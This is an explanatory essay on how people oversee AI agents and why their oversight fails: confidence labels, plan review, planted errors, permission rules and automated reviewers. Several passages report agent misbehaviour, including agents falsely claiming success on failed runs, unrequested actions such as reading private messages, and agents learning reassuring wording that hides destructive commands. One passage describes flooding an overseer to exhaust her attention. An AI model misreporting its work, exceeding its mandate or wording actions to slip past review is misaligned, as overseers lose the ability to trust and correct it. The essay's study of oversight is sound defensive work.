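An overseer with a wrong belief needs better information, ideally about the particular action she is reviewing. One way to provide it is to attach a confidence score to each of the AI's outputs. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested this in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. Participants first chose one of five answers on their own. They then saw an AI's suggestion, marked as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on half the puzzles, whereas people in a pilot study had solved only about 26% unaided.

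The label was accurate on eight puzzles, meaning the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. Participants' accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice, compared with only 2 points on seven others where the label was misleading.

Misleading labels led people both to accept wrong suggestions and to reject correct ones. People who started with the right answer were more likely to switch to a wrong suggestion if the AI seemed confident. People who started with a wrong answer mostly accepted a correct suggestion if the AI seemed confident and mostly rejected it if the AI seemed unsure.

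Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants partly sensed when the labels were misleading, because they rated advice with accurate labels as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But ratings differed more between advice labelled high confidence (2.48 on average) and advice labelled low confidence (1.87). Participants may simply have followed the labels, which would help them when the labels were accurate and hurt them otherwise.

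No group saw the advice without labels, so the study can't show that labels are better than none. The accurate labels were far more informative than real ones would be, since high confidence always meant a right answer. Calibrated labels can be less informative than that. For example, an agent whose commands are harmless 99% of the time could mark every command "99% safe" and be correctly calibrated. The confidence score should also come from something a compromised agent can't control.

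Better information can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for reviewing what an agent had done on a computer. People found errors faster and felt more confident in their decisions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Saving time is a benefit, but the extra confidence could be a problem if it leads people to check less next time. The drones' explanations may have had a similar effect, making people more willing to accept a mistaken report.

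### Reviewing plans instead of steps

Changing when people review an agent's work mainly helps with poor attention. Claude Code's users reject far more plans than commands, so asking people to decide at the planning stage may catch them while they are still reading. Developers already oversee agents at several stages. The 17 experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results afterwards.

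*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent working on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person was involved. The 48 participants saw fewer problematic actions under strategies that used plans, but these strategies did not improve participants' success at correcting visible problematic actions as much. No strategy was best on every measure of how participants felt, though trust in the agent varied with the strategy and the context.

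Planning therefore seems to have helped mainly by preventing problems. Suppose an agent would take ten harmful actions in 100 tasks and the developer would stop three of them. If reviewing plans cuts the ten to six and she still stops 30%, about four get through instead of seven. Anyone who counted only the actions that got through might conclude that her attention had improved, even though she is no better at spotting danger.

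Plan review fails when the agent departs from the plan, or when the plan's wording obscures a dangerous step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A developer might approve a plan to "return the project to a clean state and rerun the tests" without realising that the first step means running `git reset --hard`.

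According to Chen and colleagues, having a stop button was not enough, because whether people intervened also depended partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) proposes that interfaces group an agent's actions by goal and present changes to the plan as points where the user can step in. The developer, for example, could see a notice that the agent now intends to discard work, which the original plan did not mention.

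### Practice with failures

Experiencing failures in training can correct a belief that they don't happen and teach people what to look for and how to respond. It may have helped the drivers who rehearsed an emergency take-over, and the programmers who caught more silent defects after seeing how their first solutions had performed. Dissanayake and colleagues caution that their study doesn't establish how reliably a failure makes people re-engage or how long the effect lasts. If the effect fades quickly, an organisation would need to repeat the training.

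In *Babysitting AI Agents*, participants who had experienced a failure rated it as more noticeable than those who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. Experience may have taught the first group what the failure looks like. But people only know about the failures they noticed. Someone who didn't notice their agent deleting a file would count as inexperienced, so the experienced group may have overestimated how easy such failures are to see.

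#### Planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues also propose inserting known errors into an agent's output during ordinary work and checking whether the overseer catches them. If she misses them, the organisation could try to remedy her poor attention by giving her a break, moving her to other work or retraining her. The check also measures attention, which an approval rate can't do.

Measuring an overseer's catch rate precisely takes many planted errors. An overseer who catches 70% of harmful commands in the long run could easily catch anywhere from four to nine in a set of ten. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop being useful once people try to score well on it. An overseer might learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at recognising real ones.

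Planting errors also changes the base rate that overseers expect. Suppose one real command in 1,000 is harmful, and an employer plants enough harmful commands to raise the rate to about one in 100. An overseer who adjusts to the new rate will need less evidence before she intervenes. In the earlier comparison of two equally perceptive overseers, the one who expected harm to be more common caught more of it but also refused far more harmless commands.

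On the figures in that comparison, planting would raise the employer's losses on real commands from 41 to 103 per 1,000 if a miss were 50 times as bad as a false alarm. With the same two criteria, the extra refusals would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than about 190 times as bad as a false alarm. Planting could still be worthwhile below that ratio if it kept people reading commands they would otherwise approve unread, because it would then improve their sensitivity as well as lower their criterion.

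Telling overseers how many errors are planted would let them work out the real error rate. But they wouldn't know which commands were planted, so anyone who expects a reprimand for missing one would still have good reason to keep refusing commands. An overseer could also mistake a real attack for a planted one and respond less urgently.

### Deciding first, and being warned

If the developer reads the agent's message before she looks at the project, the message may shape what she sees. Before opening the request, she could write down whether she has uncommitted work. This helps with attention because she has to think about the question herself. Mitchell and colleagues recommend committing to an answer in advance, partly because it also leaves a record for later review.

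Deciding first doesn't stop people from deferring to an AI. All of Fregosi and colleagues' participants answered before they saw any advice, but confident, wrong suggestions still led some to abandon correct answers. In the simulated drone mission, people who had already committed to an answer reversed it more than half the time when a robot disagreed. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so deciding first may have reduced these errors without eliminating them. Deciding first also can't correct an overseer's mistaken belief that the AI is more accurate than she is.

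Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. A developer who has to answer a question before every command might enter anything just to dismiss the prompt, which would be another form of over-reliance.

Warnings about automation bias are meant to correct what people believe about themselves, but the most closely related results described earlier are discouraging. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that instructions did not reliably prevent automation bias. In the blue-dot research, a warning did not stop people's idea of "blue" from shifting as blue dots became rarer. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed most silent defects despite a warning that the supplied checks were incomplete, though they might have missed more without it.

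Such a warning is also very general. The developer learns that she may be trusting her agent too much, but not which of its commands she should check more closely. She may forget the warning within hours, or respond by refusing more commands of every kind.

### Rules that stop the system without a new judgement

An overseer can decide in advance that a particular signal will stop the system. For example, the developer might block `git reset --hard` whenever `git status` lists changed files. The rule can address all three faults because it works whatever she believes, whether or not she is watching, and without any effort from her.

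The drawback is false alarms. Suppose she intends to discard changes ten times a month, and the rule delays her five minutes each time. She loses 50 minutes a month, so the rule breaks even if it prevents one four-hour loss about every five months. If she almost never leaves work uncommitted by accident, the rule may not be worth having.

A rule can also spare staff on duty an awkward decision. If OpenAI had required staff to stop any test in which agents used an unauthorised message board, they would not have been allowed to let the run continue in June. But someone would have had to think of message boards beforehand, and staff would also have had to stop any run in which agents used one harmlessly.

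The signal for overseers to act should come from the system's behavior, because its own account may be wrong. *CURA* (2026) reports that, in tests of an alarm for computer-using agents, the agents claimed success in 90% of failed runs and declared failure in none. A rule that relied on agents to report problems would have missed every failure in those tests.

#### When people write their own rules

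Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether ordinary users can protect themselves by writing rules for what an AI agent may do. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

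One group approved every action individually. A second group used an automated reviewer that let some actions run and referred the rest to the user. The third wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each.

| | Approved each action | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
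| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the user was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who approved each action, but the difference from the group with the automated reviewer was less certain. The rules spared them some prompts, but Yan found no reliable time savings after including the time spent writing the rules.

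The rules partly explain this. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. An "ask" rule only returns the decision to the person at the moment when she is likely to approve. The "never" rules worked as intended and blocked 31 unrequested actions.

But these participants approved much more than the people who were asked about everything, even though "ask" rules should have left them about as safe. The 46 unrequested actions that their rules handled without a prompt don't explain the difference. Even if participants would have refused all 46, they would still have approved 54% of the total, against 40% in the group asked about everything. Perhaps people who had written rules felt protected and read the prompts less carefully. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan put some later participants directly in the rule-writing group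 instead of assigning them at random.

The assistant was simulated, and nobody stood to lose money or data. All 31 rule-writers who were asked about one unrequested action, calling the airport to confirm a flight, said yes. Excluding that action widens the gap in approval rates to 61% versus 32%. Participants in all three groups reported high control over the assistant, so their sense of control poorly reflected what they had let it do.

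A rule also depends on software that recognises the actions it covers. Yan built a program that sorted an agent's tools into categories, and simulated a user who forbade one category at a time. The program missed 14% of the forbidden tools and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When it referred uncertain cases to the user, the share of forbidden tools that could pass without review fell to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. If one tool in 100 were forbidden, the user would get about 100 extra prompts for each additional forbidden tool caught, and might approve that tool anyway.

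### Letting software review the routine actions

Automated review is meant to save people's attention for the actions that need it. In Yan's study, the reviewer referred ten actions to the user, including all seven that the user had not requested. Unrequested actions therefore made up 70% of the prompts in this group, compared with 39% when people had to approve every action. Participants still approved 46% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than people without a reviewer, even though the higher share gave them reason to be more suspicious of each prompt. They may not have realised how selective the reviewer was, and the screen showed no recommendation to refuse.

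People may also come to trust the reviewer so much that they stop checking what it lets through. Whether this makes them less safe depends on how well they checked before. If a reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions and its users stop checking entirely, an overseer who used to miss 80% is much safer, but one who used to miss 5% is now twice as likely to let harm through. Anthropic's classifier, which blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands, would be a large improvement for most of the testers in that study.

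A reviewer can also refer too many actions to a human overseer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models human attention as a limited resource and argues that sending more actions to a tired person can make a system less safe. Suppose a reviewer refers the day's ten most suspicious actions, which include three of the four harmful ones. If the overseer catches 80% of the harmful actions she sees, she stops 2.4 on average. If the reviewer instead refers 100 actions, including all four harmful ones, and she is so tired that she catches only 20%, she stops 0.8 on average. An attacker could exploit this by flooding her with suspicious but harmless requests before sending a harmful one. The paper therefore argues that a good reviewer has to limit how many actions it refers, even though some harmful actions will then never reach a person.

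### A legal duty to enable awareness

*Article 14*, the human-oversight provision of the EU's AI Act, addresses automation bias. It requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The override and stop requirements make intervention easier, while the awareness requirement concerns the overseer's beliefs and attention.

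For some systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. If each independently missed 30% of false matches, together they would miss 9%, but if the second always deferred to the first, they would still miss 30%.

These duties do not apply yet, because amendments adopted in July postponed their start from 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, they will start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as education and asylum. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which concerns AI in products already subject to EU safety rules. The Commission's text of Article 14 shows no changes to the duties themselves. The duties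 would probably not cover the developer's coding agent unless she used it in one of the high-risk areas.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the awareness duty will be hard to enforce. Awareness is an internal state, and a single bad decision rarely proves bias. A developer who approves a harmful command may have been biased, but she may also have misunderstood it or reasonably judged it safe.

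Often nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier describe an AI system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for job interviews. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% minimum set by a common rule of thumb. An overseer might still consider the selection fair, and a court applying discrimination law could take a third view. Without agreement on the right answer, a court can't easily establish that the overseer was wrong to accept the AI's choice, let alone that automation bias was the reason.

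The law also places the explicit duty on the company that provides the system, although the organisation that uses it controls many causes of the bias, such as workload and training. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to issue a notice. They think it should require measures that work, since Article 14 demands effective oversight. They also note that the duty could lead overseers to overcorrect, rejecting good output to prove their independence. If a court had to decide, they expect it would rely on expert witnesses, who could look for signs of inattention in records such as how long an overseer took over each decision.

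### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

All of these remedies leave some decisions to a person who can still judge them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents damages this ability. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over.

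An AI agent adds to the problem by producing more plans, tool calls and explanations than anyone can follow. The developer starts approving actions out of habit and loses track of her own project. After a year she may no longer remember how its parts fit together, and could read a dangerous command carefully without seeing what it would destroy.

The agent may also adapt to her inattention. For example, it could describe the same command as "returning the project to a clean state" or as "discarding your changes to three files." Hurried users will probably approve the first description more often. If the agent's maker counts approvals as successes and trains on them, the agent will learn to write reassuring descriptions, which make careful review even harder. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility, and it could happen without anyone intending it.

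Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions during a plan already under way, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Another objection is that clearer explanations will solve the problem. They agree that better tools would help, but point out that explanations can be wrong, and that no interface can fix an exhausting shift or a manager who rewards speed. They also respond to the suggestion that better-aligned systems won't need overseers. They argue that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on human approval can't produce them if the people approving are not paying attention.

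The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence for it concerns people who use AI to write or solve problems, and several accounts of inattentive oversight are self-reports. Some findings from earlier sections count against it. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt their agent more often than new users do, and experience with AI agents made no clear difference to how many silent defects programmers caught. Neither rules out a gradual loss of skill, because people who lost interest or ability may have stopped using the tools.

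The right remedy also depends on whether overseers are losing skill or getting tired. The drop in refusals within a single session of Anthropic's test can't be a loss of programming skill, and a break might reverse it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks and shorter shifts for fatigue, and regular work without AI to preserve skill. A company could find out which it needs by planting the same kinds of error at the start and end of a day, and again six months later. Overseers who did well every morning but badly every evening would need rest, and if their morning results declined over the six months, they would also need regular work without AI.
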